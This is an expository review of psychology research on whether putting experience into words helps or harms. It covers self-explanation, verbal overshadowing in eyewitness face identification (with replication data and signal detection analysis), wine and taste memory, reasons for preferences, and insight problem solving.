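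Bisra and four colleagues published the broadest summary of this research in 2018, and Bisra's thesis gives the results in detail. They found 69 comparisons, covering 5,917 learners, between people told or prompted to explain to themselves and people who were not. They left out studies in which an experimenter only reminded people to keep talking, so their results apply to explaining, not thinking aloud. Overall, the self-explainers scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average (measured as Hedges' g). If scores follow a normal curve, the average self-explainer would do better than about 71 percent of the comparison group.

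| Comparisons included | Number | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Comparison group got no additional explanation | 41 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Comparison group got a ready-made explanation | 6 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Comparison group used another study technique | 7 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Self-explainers took longer | 16 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
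| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.65 |

The comparison with ready-made explanations is the most informative about why explaining works. Only six studies made it, but in them students who received explanations from a teacher did about a third of a standard deviation worse than students who produced their own. Hausmann and VanLehn describe a "coverage hypothesis", on which self-explaining helps only because it supplies information that the lesson left out. That hypothesis predicts that the two groups would do equally well, so producing the explanation seems to have some value of its own.

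A bigger problem is study time, which most of the studies didn't report separately for the two groups. Where the times were equal, the benefit was smaller than where the self-explainers took longer, though this difference could be due to chance. But in a study of schoolchildren learning mathematics, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson gave the comparison group extra problems to fill the time that others spent explaining, and the two groups ended up with similar scores. For a teacher with a fixed hour, the advantage of self-explanation is probably less than 0.55, and in some subjects more practice might work as well.

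The benefit also depends on what people explain. Prompts to explain a concept in the material had an average effect of 0.87. Prompts to explain one's own planning or performance had an average effect of 0.19, with an interval that included zero, though only three studies used them. This fits Ericsson and Simon's doubt that people have ready access to the reasons for their own behaviour. A student explaining how the heart works can check her explanation against the text, but she has much less to check it against when she explains how she made a decision.

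Unpublished failures are unlikely to account for the whole benefit. Bisra calculates that it would take 274 missing studies with no effect to pull the average below 0.1. However, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests given straight after the lesson, but much less evidence that self-explanation reliably helps in classrooms or improves retention after a delay.

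### Where the two views agree and where they conflict

This does not contradict the finding that describing a face can impair recognition, because a witness who describes a face is neither thinking aloud nor explaining a lesson to herself. Ericsson (2002) discusses verbal overshadowing within the same theory and stresses that think-aloud procedures let people express their thoughts freely. Under this theory, asking people to do more than that could do harm, even though explaining has mostly helped in the tasks researchers chose to study.

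Ericsson and Simon had discussed a similar harm ten years before the robbery experiments. In 1947, Hendrix reported that people who put a principle into words after learning it became worse at applying it to new cases. Phelan later obtained similar results with pictures and noticed that people's descriptions tended to mention different features from the ones that defined the concept. Ericsson and Simon argue that these people had not learned the concept in words, so they had to make up a verbal version from whatever came to mind. This is close to recoding interference, but Ericsson and Simon describe how the poor description arises and don't claim that it competes with a memory.

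Sowder found no such harm when he repeated this kind of experiment. He suspected that this was because Hendrix had required a complete statement of the principle and he had not. Both here and in the face experiment by Meissner, Brigham and Kelley, the harm appeared or grew when people had to say more than they readily could.

Timing may matter as well. In a study by Freund, people who described a scene while looking at it were much better at recognising it later. Someone describing a picture in front of her can look again and notice more, but a witness describing the robber from memory has nothing to check her description against. So Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for harm from describing, but can't predict when it will occur without something more, such as Schooler's hypotheses.

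The two views do conflict over tasks in which the useful thinking may never reach short-term memory. Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams that all had the same scrambled letter order. People came to rely on that order, and even preferred solutions that fitted it when others were possible, without reporting that they had noticed it. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, they could think aloud without harm. They would have little to say, and their automatic thinking would continue as before. On Schooler's view, even a little talk might draw them away from thoughts they can't express towards ones they can. Psychologists have debated this mainly for insight problems, which are puzzles whose solutions seem to come suddenly.

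The 2011 average covers visual tasks, but it can't settle the question because a visual task can be easy to put into words. In the 8-puzzle, for example, "move 7 up" describes a move well. A better test would use a task that people can do but can barely talk about, and would ask them only to think aloud. Even then, people with nothing to say fall silent, and experimenters usually remind them to keep talking. That reminder may lead people to invent things to say, which would put them at Level 3.

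## Whether describing a face weakens memory or makes witnesses cautious

In the 1990 robbery experiments, describing the robber lowered the rate of correct identifications by more than 20 percentage points. Later studies tended to find a smaller drop. In 2001, Meissner and Brigham combined the existing lineup studies and found a small average impairment, which Chin and Schooler give as a *Zr* of 0.12, roughly a correlation of 0.12. When Alogna and colleagues re-analysed the same data as differences in percentage correct, they found a drop of about 12 points. The two figures agree, since a correlation of 0.12 means a gap of 12 points, such as 56 percent against 44, if about half of all participants choose correctly and the groups are equally large.

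The true average may be smaller still. If the loss really is 12 points, a study with 40 people in each group will find a statistically significant result only about one time in five. So if nearly all the published studies of that size succeed, some failures probably went unpublished. Francis reported in 2012 that the studies of verbal overshadowing contained more significant results than would be expected from their sample sizes. Meissner and Brigham had looked for missing studies with a more traditional method and found little sign of any, but Alogna and colleagues think Francis's method is more sensitive when samples are small.

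Some studies found no effect, and in others the people who described the face did better. Meissner and Brigham noticed that the harm was smaller when there was a delay between the description and the lineup, but the studies with long delays also used different faces and filler tasks, so the delay might not have been the reason.

### One experiment in 31 laboratories

The editors of a psychology journal therefore organised the replication that Alogna and colleagues published in 2014. Schooler helped to write the protocol and supplied the original film and photographs. Each of the 31 laboratories, from 10 countries, registered its plans before collecting data, and the organisers averaged all the results, so nobody could omit a disappointing one. Every laboratory in the first round had to test at least 50 people in each condition. The analysis included only White participants, because the robber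 was White and Fallshore and Schooler had found that describing a face of another race did not impair recognition.

In the first round, the 20-minute crossword came after the description by mistake. Before anyone had analysed that round, the organisers decided to run a second in the intended order, so they can't have added it because they disliked the first result. Twenty-two laboratories took part in the second round, and the organisers lowered the minimum to 30 people per condition.

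| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Order after the film | Description, crossword, lineup | Crossword, description, lineup |
| Correct identifications, controls | 55% | 54% |
| Correct identifications, describers | 51% | 38% |
| Average difference in points (95% interval) | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |
| Range across laboratories | −17.5 to +14.0 | −29.0 to −10.6 |
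| Difference in the matching 1990 experiment | −22 | −25 |

In both rounds, results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. All 22 laboratories in the second round found that describers did worse. In the first round, 10 of the 31 found that describers did better, and no single laboratory could rule out an effect of zero. The combined first-round data still show that describers did slightly worse, although a count of individual successes would have suggested a clear failure to replicate.

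Rolf Zwaan, whose laboratory took part in the replication, wrote on his blog that he had expected it to fail and that his laboratory hadn't found the effect. A reader pointed out that the laboratory's difference was about 5 points, almost exactly the average for the round, and Zwaan agreed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true loss, a laboratory would need roughly 2,400 people in each group if the loss were 4 points and about 150 if it were 16.

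Schooler suggested that the effect was declining over the years. The second round gives little support for this, since 16 points is fairly close to the original 25. The first round looks more like a decline, but the 1990 experiment with that order was so small that its 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 44 points to a loss of less than 1, so it may have overestimated the effect. The 1990 experiment also differed slightly from the first round. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes say the gap before its lineup was 20 minutes, but Alogna and colleagues, who worked with Schooler on the protocol, say it was 10.

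### Why the order matters

Controls did equally well in both rounds, so the describers account for nearly all of the difference. Describing the robber hurt their performance about four times as much when they did it late and went straight to the lineup. This is much better evidence about timing than Meissner and Brigham's averages, because the film, tasks and photographs stayed the same. It still doesn't show whether the extra harm came from the longer wait before the description or the shorter one after it.

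Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues, in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, tested some of the delays in between. In 2020 they showed the robbery film online to 4,501 American adults, who solved Sudoku puzzles for 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes and then either described the robber or listed capitals. Describing the robber made almost no difference after 5 or 10 minutes, but it lowered performance by 7 points after 15 minutes and 6 points after 20. From a second study of 3,174 people, they concluded that the harm begins abruptly once the delay between seeing the face and describing it reaches somewhere between 12 and 14 minutes.

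This doesn't separate the two intervals either, because Protzko and colleagues kept the total time constant by adding more Sudoku after the description, so people who waited longer before describing waited less before the lineup. Chance could also easily explain the jump in the first study, where the losses at 10 and 15 minutes were 1 and 7 points, each with a standard error of about 3. But the people who described the robber after 15 minutes then did five minutes of Sudoku before the lineup and still did worse than controls, so the harm doesn't seem to require a lineup immediately after the description.

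They also asked some participants to write for only one minute, starting 20 minutes after the film. The loss was about as large as with five minutes of writing. Schooler's idea that more describing produces a bigger shift predicts a smaller loss with one minute of writing, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

*Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* reports an experiment with 509 children and adults. Some waited a day before describing a man's face, and others waited a day between describing it and seeing the lineup. Overall, 39 percent of describers identified him, compared with 64 percent of controls, and the researchers found no association between delay and accuracy. If descriptions lose most of their effect within 20 minutes, a day should have made a clear difference. However, each combination of age, task and delay had only about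 20 people, so the experiment could have missed such a difference.

### The case for caution

None of these results shows that the describers remembered the robber less well. Describing him may have changed only their response criterion. A witness who has struggled for five minutes and produced "brown hair, ordinary nose" may conclude that her memory is worse than she had thought, and so answer "not present" even though the robber looks as familiar as he would have otherwise.

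Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, argued for this account with three experiments. In the first, participants watched an event, described the perpetrator, and then saw a lineup that either contained him or did not. Describing him made them more reluctant to choose anyone, whether or not he was in the lineup. In the second, participants had to choose someone, and describing the perpetrator did not affect how often they were right. The third experiment gave essentially the same results.

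The strongest evidence comes from the second experiment, in which taking away the "not present" option removed the harm from describing a face. If describing had damaged the memory or left people comparing separate features such as noses and chins, they should have done worse even when they had to choose a face. The result suggests that describing did harm only by making people more likely to answer "not present". Clare and Lewandowsky also fitted a computer model to their data and reached the same conclusion.

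The 2014 replication partly supports the caution explanation. Participants who failed to pick the robber either picked someone else or answered "not present". Wrong picks made up a smaller share of errors among describers than among controls, by 12 percentage points in the first round and 15 in the second. The 1990 study found no such difference, but it had far fewer participants.

But if caution alone explained the effect, similar increases in caution should produce similar losses of correct identifications. The mix of errors changed by about the same amount in both rounds, yet the loss was four times as large in the second. The mix of errors is only a rough measure of caution, and its intervals are wide, but something besides caution may have contributed to the loss when people described the robber late. Alogna and colleagues add that the extra "not present" answers could themselves come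 from a distorted memory. A witness whose memory of the robber has changed may not recognize him, and so say he isn't there.

Protzko and colleagues' data show how hard it is to tell weaker memory from greater caution. Among people who wrote for five minutes after a 20-minute wait, 39 percent of describers answered "not present", compared with 23 percent of controls. Among those who chose someone, 39 percent of each group picked the robber. This equal accuracy seems to suggest that describing the face only made people more cautious. But in that case the doubtful describers would have declined to choose, and the rest should have been right more often than controls. In the group that waited 15 minutes, describers who chose someone were right less often than controls who did, 32 percent of the time against 39.

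The criterion account also doesn't easily explain some of the earlier evidence for Schooler's view. A person who describes her father's face doesn't learn that her memory of the robber is poor, unless the effort makes her doubt her memory for faces in general. It's also unclear why listening to music or doing a maze should restore her confidence in a memory she has just judged to be poor.

### Telling caution from a weaker memory

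The main difficulty is that the robber was always in the lineup, so "not present" was always wrong and more caution could only make a witness less accurate. In a real case the suspect may be innocent, and "not present" may be the right answer. To tell whether describing a face weakens memory or makes witnesses cautious, researchers also need to know how often people pick an innocent suspect.

An invented example shows why. Suppose witnesses make a yes-or-no decision about one suspect. Among controls, 54 percent pick the culprit when he is there, and 10 percent pick an innocent suspect when he isn't. Only 42 percent of describers pick the culprit. If the experiment tests only lineups with the culprit present, we learn only that describers did 12 percentage points worse. If 5 percent of describers pick an innocent suspect when the culprit is absent, they have become more cautious about picking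 anyone. If the figure is still 10 percent, they are worse than controls at telling the culprit from an innocent suspect.

Signal detection theory puts numbers on this difference. It assumes that any face gives a witness some feeling of familiarity. For innocent suspects, this feeling varies around an average in a bell curve. For culprits it varies just as much, but around a higher average. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of familiarity a witness requires before she says yes. Researchers can work out discriminability from the two rates:

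*d′* = *z*(correct identification rate) − *z*(false identification rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.10 for 54 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent, so the controls' *d′* is 0.10 − (−1.28), or 1.38. Their criterion must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the average innocent suspect, because 10 percent of a bell curve lies higher than that.

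| | Pick the culprit | Pick an innocent suspect | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 54% | 10% | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| Describers who are more cautious | 42% | 5% | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Describers who discriminate less well | 42% | 10% | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The cautious describers can tell the culprit from an innocent man about as well as the controls can, but they need a face to seem more familiar before they choose it. In the last row, the criterion is unchanged, but the culprit seems less familiar relative to an innocent man, so fewer witnesses find him familiar enough to choose.

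The difference matters to a court. Suppose that half of all suspects are guilty. When a control witness picks the suspect, she is right in 54 of 64 cases, or 84 percent. Cautious describers would be right 89 percent of the time (42 of 47), and describers who are worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones would be right 81 percent of the time (42 of 52). A judge who knew only that describing a face lowers correct identifications by 12 points wouldn't know whether to trust a describer's identification more or less.

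### Lineups without the culprit

Wilson and colleagues repeated the robbery experiment online with both culprit-present and culprit-absent lineups. They used the original film and photographs but showed only six faces per lineup, to have enough fillers (men known to be innocent) to replace the robber. Because the culprit-absent lineups had no designated suspect, they estimated false identifications by dividing the number of people who picked anyone by six. Two further experiments used a showup, in which the witness sees one photograph and says whether it shows the culprit. Police use showups because they can arrange them soon after a crime.

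To measure discriminability, the researchers used people's confidence ratings as well as their choices. They first counted only the most confident choices as identifications, then added the next most confident, and so on, calculating the rates of correct and false identifications at each step. If one group has a higher rate of correct identifications than another at the same rate of false ones, it has better discriminability, however cautious either group is. They summarised each group's pairs of rates as the area under a curve.

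Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, used much the same method with a new film and new faces. Reviewers approved their plan before they collected data from 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. Participants watched a 25-second film of a middle-aged man stealing a handbag from a parked car, solved anagrams for 20 minutes, and then either described him or listed capitals. Immediately afterwards they saw a six-person lineup, which included the thief for half of them.

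| Experiment | When people described him | Correct identifications, controls → describers | False identifications, controls → describers | Describers' discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, lineup | Straight after the film | 49% → 52% | 11% → 9% | No significant difference |
| Wilson and colleagues, lineup | 20 minutes later | 62% → 38% | 9% → 7% | Lower |
| Wilson and colleagues, showup | Straight after the film | 65% → 57% | 29% → 18% | No significant difference |
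| Wilson and colleagues, showup | 20 minutes later | 68% → 43% | 25% → 17% | Lower |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 18–30 | 20 minutes later | 60% → 44% | 5.6% → 3.1% | No significant difference |
| Holdstock and colleagues, aged 60+ | 20 minutes later | 37% → 20% | 6.1% → 3.6% | No significant difference |

False identifications fell in every row, so describing a face seems to make people more cautious. The change can be large. When the handbag thief was absent, 84 of 250 young controls picked somebody, compared with 47 of 250 young describers. Clare and Lewandowsky were right about this part of the effect, which studies that always included the culprit couldn't have shown.

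Wilson and colleagues also found a loss of discriminability, but only among people who described the robber after 20 minutes. The showups illustrate this most simply because each is a yes-or-no decision about one suspect, so the formula for *d′* applies directly. When the description came straight after the film, the formula gives 0.94 for controls and 1.09 for describers. When it came 20 minutes later, the formula gives 1.14 for controls and 0.78 for describers, a larger drop than the one in the invented example.

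Holdstock and colleagues used the order that does the most harm and found no significant loss of discriminability, so they attribute the drop in correct identifications to caution. This is weaker evidence against a loss than it sounds, because describers had lower discriminability in both age groups. The areas under their curves were 22 to 29 percent smaller than the controls', though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The planning calculation also looks optimistic. For 500 people per condition and an effect like the one Wilson and colleagues found, it gives a *Z* of 1.893 and a *p*-value of 0.00056, but that *Z* corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.06. If the *Z* is right, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

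They also point out that their data can't separate two possible meanings of "caution". Describers may demand more familiarity before they choose, or describing may make every face in the lineup, guilty or innocent, seem less familiar while their standard stays the same. The second would change how people experience the faces without affecting their ability to tell them apart.

### What people write after a delay

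Wilson and colleagues suspected that late descriptions do more harm because they contain less distinctive detail. They picked ten words for features that helped tell the robber from the fillers, such as "chin", "jaw" and "wavy", and ten for features that didn't, such as "white", "male" and "brown". People who described him straight after the film used more of the helpful words than people who waited 20 minutes, while the two groups used about the same number of unhelpful words. The difference in helpful words was small (0.22 standard deviations), and the researchers chose the words themselves.

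They then gave 128 students who hadn't seen the film one description each and asked them to find the robber among eight faces. Fourteen percent of those who read an early description picked him, compared with 3 percent of those who read a late one. Guessing would give 12.5 percent in a perfectly fair lineup, so even the early descriptions seem to have helped little. The late ones may have pointed readers towards other men. If witnesses rely on their own descriptions in the same way, a late description could lead them to the wrong face, as recoding interference predicts.

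With so few readers, 3 percent is about two people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who described the robber early also had 20 minutes to forget what they had written and may have relied on it less. Wilson and colleagues suggest adding another 20 minutes between a late description and the lineup to test this.

The result also suggests one reason the two sets of experiments disagree. Wilson and colleagues, like Alogna and colleagues and Protzko and colleagues, used the 1990 photographs. If a typical late description of this robber fits one of his seven fillers better than it fits him, describing him will reduce discriminability in every laboratory that uses these photographs. Holdstock and colleagues drew their fillers at random from a pool of 36, so a description was less likely to favour the same wrong man each time. The 2014 replication firmly established that the effect occurs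 with one robber and one set of fillers, but it can't show how often the effect would occur with others.

The experiments partly support both accounts. People become more cautious after describing a face. When they describe it after a delay and see the lineup immediately afterwards, they probably also become somewhat worse at recognising it, at least with some faces. How much worse is unclear, and no one has yet shown which of the two memory mechanisms is responsible.

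### Confident witnesses

A court hearing from a witness who has already identified a suspect needs to know how likely she is to be right. Wilson and colleagues calculated this at each level of confidence by dividing correct identifications by all identifications of a suspect, guilty or innocent. In the lineup experiment with late descriptions, fewer describers than controls were highly confident, but those who were highly confident were right 91 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for highly confident controls. The difference wasn't significant, even though describers as a group had much lower discriminability.

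Holdstock and colleagues found the same pattern. Older people discriminated less well than younger people, but highly confident older witnesses were usually right, whether or not they had described the thief. Controls were most accurate when they chose within six seconds. Speed didn't predict accuracy among young people who had described the thief, so it may be a less useful clue after a description.

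These percentages assume that the culprit is in half of all lineups. If the culprit is there less often, a larger share of identifications will be wrong. In the invented example, controls who pick the suspect are right 84 percent of the time when half of suspects are guilty, but only 64 percent when a quarter are.

Confidence may also depend on what the witness describes. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* reports a study in which 209 students saw a series of faces and spent 30 seconds on a task after each one. Some described features such as the eyes and nose, some described character traits, and others counted backwards or did sums. Later, they tried to recognise the faces, shown from a different angle and mixed with new ones. The researchers predicted that describing features would raise confidence more than accuracy, whereas describing traits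 would raise both together. As the title indicates, the kind of description affected how confidence related to accuracy. This matters because the police need descriptions of features rather than character traits. But the students described each face immediately after seeing it, as in the studies where describing helps, and they never saw a lineup, so the study can't show whether a witness who describes one criminal becomes more cautious or less able to recognise him.

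### What police and courts can do

The police need a description, but they can partly control when they ask for one. Wilson and colleagues advise them to take it as soon as possible after the crime. The 2014 replication supports this, since people who described the robber straight after the film lost only 4 points. An early description is probably also better for finding the suspect.

Police should avoid asking a witness for a detailed description shortly before she looks at faces. Holdstock and colleagues note that this isn't unusual, because officers sometimes take a description and then show the witness photographs of people who fit it. If officers already have a good description, they should probably not ask her to describe the culprit's features again before the lineup. None of these experiments tested a second description, so this advice is inferred from the effects of a first one.

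All of this evidence comes from people who watched a short film, mostly on a computer, and saw the lineup within half an hour. Real witnesses may be frightened and may wait days or weeks to see a lineup. The study with children and adults included waits of a day, and the harm in that study didn't clearly depend on when people gave the description. Wilson and colleagues call for tests over longer periods, which are needed to find out how much a prompt description protects a witness who sees the lineup a month later.

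Judges and jurors shouldn't discount an identification just because the witness had described the culprit. The witness's confidence when first making the choice is much more informative, so the police should record it then. Confidence is better evidence after a lineup than after a showup. Highly confident witnesses were right over 90 percent of the time with a lineup, but with a showup they were right 80 percent of the time in one experiment and 87 percent in the other.

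If a witness describes a man in detail and then says he isn't in the lineup, the police have less reason than usual to drop their suspect. In the invented example, 46 percent of controls fail to pick a guilty suspect and 90 percent don't pick an innocent one, so a control is about twice as likely to refuse when the suspect is innocent. Among describers, 58 percent fail to pick a guilty suspect, and a refusal is only about 1.6 times as likely when he is innocent. The difference is the same whether describing the face made them more cautious or worse at recognising it.

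## Whether the effect extends to tastes, insight problems and practised movements

Schooler's explanations of the face results aren't specific to faces. If describing a face makes it harder to recognise because people know more about it than they can say, describing a taste, a preference, a half-solved puzzle or a golf swing might cause similar problems. Researchers have tested all of these, though mostly with a few dozen people at a time, whereas thousands have taken part in the face experiments.

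### Wine drinkers with and without the vocabulary

Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, propose that describing an experience harms memory when a person's perceptual skill exceeds their vocabulary. People who rarely drink red wine notice little in it and can say little about it, so they lose nothing by relying on words. Professional tasters notice a great deal but can also describe it precisely. Under this hypothesis, the people at risk are regular drinkers who have learned to taste differences but not to name them.

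Wine is better suited to testing this than faces, because wine drinkers vary in both tasting experience and vocabulary, while hardly anyone has an expert vocabulary for faces. Melcher and Schooler sorted 107 adults by how often they drank red wine and how much wine training they had. Everyone tasted a red wine for one minute from an opaque, covered cup. Some then spent four minutes describing the wine in enough detail for someone else to pick it out, while the others did a crossword. Everyone then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated each from 1 (certainly not the same wine) to 7 (certainly the same).

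A person's score was her rating of the original wine minus her average rating of the other three. If she gave the original a 6 and the others 1, 2 and 3, she scored 4. A perfect score was 6, and someone who couldn't tell the wines apart would score about 0.

| | Novices | Regular drinkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 39 | 43 | 25 |
| How often they drank red wine | Less than once a month | 7 times a month | 10 times a month |
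| Score on a wine quiz (out of 4) | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Effect of describing the first wine | Better, but not significantly | Worse | No clear effect |

Among the people who did the crossword, the regular drinkers recognised the wine about as well as the experts, and both groups did better than the novices. The regular drinkers therefore had skill to lose. Those who described the wine scored worse than those who did the crossword, by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation when calculated from the test statistic.

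Melcher and Schooler also found that good scores were predicted by how often people drank red wine among those who did the crossword, and by quiz performance among those who described the wine. One would expect this if describing a wine leads people to rely on what they can say about it instead of what they tasted.

The novices' improvement surprised the researchers. Many novices had filled the four minutes by repeating one or two features, such as how bitter the Shiraz was. This would have helped if the other three wines were less bitter. Similarly, in Hatano and colleagues' network, a description of a face is useful when it fits the target and doesn't fit the alternatives.

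The evidence is weakest for the experts, because the reported statistics imply that 16 of them described the wine and only nine did the crossword, too few to show that vocabulary protected them. The effect disappeared when everyone repeated the procedure with a second set of wines. Because the descriptions had hardly changed, Melcher and Schooler suggest that people had learned to switch between words and tastes. Chance could also explain the result. The only groups whose scores changed significantly were the regular drinkers who wrote descriptions and the novices who did the crossword. Both had done badly the first time, and groups that do badly partly through bad luck tend to do better on a second try. But experiments with faces and music have also found that the harm fades after the first trial, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

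The same two researchers later tested their hypothesis with mushrooms, which few people know much about. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition only among people they had first trained to tell mushrooms apart by sight. This is better evidence than the wine study that perceptual skill matters, because the wine study compared people who also differed in many other ways.

Attempts to repeat the wine result have given it less support. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tested 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers without expert training. Verbal overshadowing should have impaired the regular drinkers, but the results suggested that describing a wine may help people tell it from others.

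*Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016) reports an experiment in which 24 wine experts and 24 novices smelled wines, wine-related odours and common odours, and later tried to remember them. Half of the participants also named the smells. The experts remembered the wines better than the novices did, but not the other odours. They were also better at naming odours, but the experts who were best at naming them did not remember them any better. Experts' better memory for wine therefore does not seem to depend on their vocabulary.

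This doesn't refute Melcher and Schooler, who claimed only that a good vocabulary prevents describing from doing harm. Naming a smell is also a much smaller task than writing about it for four minutes. But it does make more plausible their other suggestion that experts escape harm because they are used to switching between tasting and talking. If so, a regular drinker would gain little from memorising a list of wine terms, and would have to practise describing wines while tasting them.

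### Giving reasons for a preference

It is harder to say whether words have made someone's preferences worse than whether they have impaired wine recognition, because preferences have no right answer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, used expert opinion as the standard. Forty-nine students rated several brands of strawberry jam, and those who first analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than those who only tasted and rated. According to *Thoughts Beyond Words*, the experts were tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports*, and the students' ratings closely followed the attitudes implied by their written reasons.

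In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, and that rating every attribute made the courses look more alike.

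In the jam experiment, a student who prefers a runny jam that the experts marked down hasn't made a mistake. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who explain how to run the experiment as a class exercise, are therefore too generous in calling the expert ratings "an objective criterion of quality". The ratings have some value as a standard because the students who gave no reasons largely agreed with them, so they seem to reflect what people like when they aren't asked for reasons. Students' evaluations provided a better standard for the courses, though even a popular course can be wrong for a particular student.

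Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and designed an experiment to get round it by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone rated the posters. The experimenter then told each woman she could take one home, and left the room while the woman picked a rolled-up copy from a bin.

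Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation per question on average.

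The written reasons suggest why the choices changed. For each humorous poster, the women gave about two reasons for liking it and one for disliking it. For the paintings, the numbers were nearly even. It's easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about Monet's water lilies. The women's ratings then followed their reasons closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues think the reasons faded over the next few weeks and the women's usual taste returned, so some regretted their choice.

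This explanation fits the women who took a humorous poster and later liked it less, but the researchers reached only six of them in the group that had given reasons. It fits less well with the women who gave reasons and still took a painting. They had made the usual choice and had no cause to regret it, yet they were also less satisfied than the women who took a painting without giving reasons. The difference may mean little, because the women's own choices determined who was in these smaller groups. It could also mean that giving reasons reduces satisfaction even when people don't choose the wrong poster.

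Later satisfaction is a fairer standard than expert opinion because it uses each person's own taste, but it has problems too. People may tire of a humorous poster sooner than a painting, however they came to choose it. Only one woman in the comparison group took a humorous poster, so the experiment can't show whether people who choose one without giving reasons also tire of it. Giving people posters at random after they have written their reasons could test this. Three and a half weeks is also a short time to live with a picture, though it's long enough to see whether most people hang it up.

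Knowledge of art seemed to protect people from the effect, much as Melcher and Schooler would expect. Women who had taken more art courses changed their ratings less after giving reasons, and their reasons for liking or disliking the paintings were more consistent with one another. The sample was too small to establish the difference.

It isn't clear, however, that words caused any of this. The participants had to explain their feelings, which Ericsson and Simon would put at Level 3, where they expected verbalizing to change people's thinking. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who concentrated on their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in this way. Explaining is also harmless when the obvious reasons are the real ones. Their example is a can opener, which people like because it opens cans. The jam and poster studies are therefore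 better evidence about the danger of looking for reasons than about that of putting a taste into words.

### Puzzles that people solve suddenly

*Thoughts Beyond Words* defines an insight problem as one that an average person is able to solve but will probably get stuck on, and is then likely to solve suddenly if she keeps trying. For example, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of four to five. How many must you take out, without looking, to be sure of getting two of the same colour? People are tempted to use the ratio to work out probabilities, which doesn't help because the match must be certain. They solve the problem when they see that the ratio doesn't matter. The answer is three, because the first two socks might be different colours but a third has to match one of them.

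In an analytic problem, such as working out who committed a crime from four suspects' statements, the obvious approach works and a person can report each step. Metcalfe and Wiebe found that people judged how close they were to a solution well on analytic problems but badly on insight problems, which suggests that they can't observe what leads to an insight. Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks therefore expected talking to interfere with insight, because it might keep a person focused on the ideas she already has when she needs a new one.

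In one experiment, students worked on six insight problems. Two minutes into each problem, the experimenters stopped them for a minute and a half. Some wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, and others did a crossword. The writers solved 36 percent of the problems and the crossword group 46 percent. A second experiment added a group that worked without a break, in case the crossword had refreshed people. The writers solved 37 percent, the crossword group 47 percent and the uninterrupted group 51 percent, so the break hadn't helped.

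In the first experiment, the writers were behind before they wrote anything. After two minutes, they had solved 15 percent of the problems, compared with 22 percent in the crossword group. This difference could be chance, but the students knew from the start that they would have to report their strategies, and Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks suggest that some may have begun describing their thoughts to themselves.

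Writing down one's strategies is quite different from thinking aloud, so the last two experiments tested thinking aloud. Students solved three insight problems and three analytic ones, either in silence or while saying whatever crossed their minds. Thinking aloud reduced the number of insight problems they solved but not the number of analytic ones. The fourth experiment repeated this comparison with 20 people per group, and the groups' solution rates differed by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than 2 on analytic ones. Since the analytic problems were at least as hard, talking can't simply have interfered with thinking in general.

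Other students in the fourth experiment got a hint that some problems require a fresh approach. The hint was meant to help anyone who felt committed to an approach after saying it aloud. But thinking aloud still lowered these students' scores on the insight problems by 22 points, and this time it also lowered their scores on the analytic problems, by 29. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks think the hint made people search their memories for a trick even when there was none. They may be right, but they hadn't predicted this. If they are right, whether talking does harm depends on how a person approaches a problem as well as on the type of problem.

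For the think-aloud experiments, the researchers picked the three insight problems on which writing had earlier harmed performance the most. This was a sensible way to look for an effect, but it would tend to exaggerate the harm, and we can learn little from the results about insight problems in general.

Other researchers haven't found the same harm. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg used the candle problem, in which people must see that a box of tacks can serve as a shelf to fix a candle to a wall. The 34 people who thought aloud did as well as the 18 who worked silently. Weisberg later reported that thinking aloud had no effect on three insight problems, with 55 people in each group.

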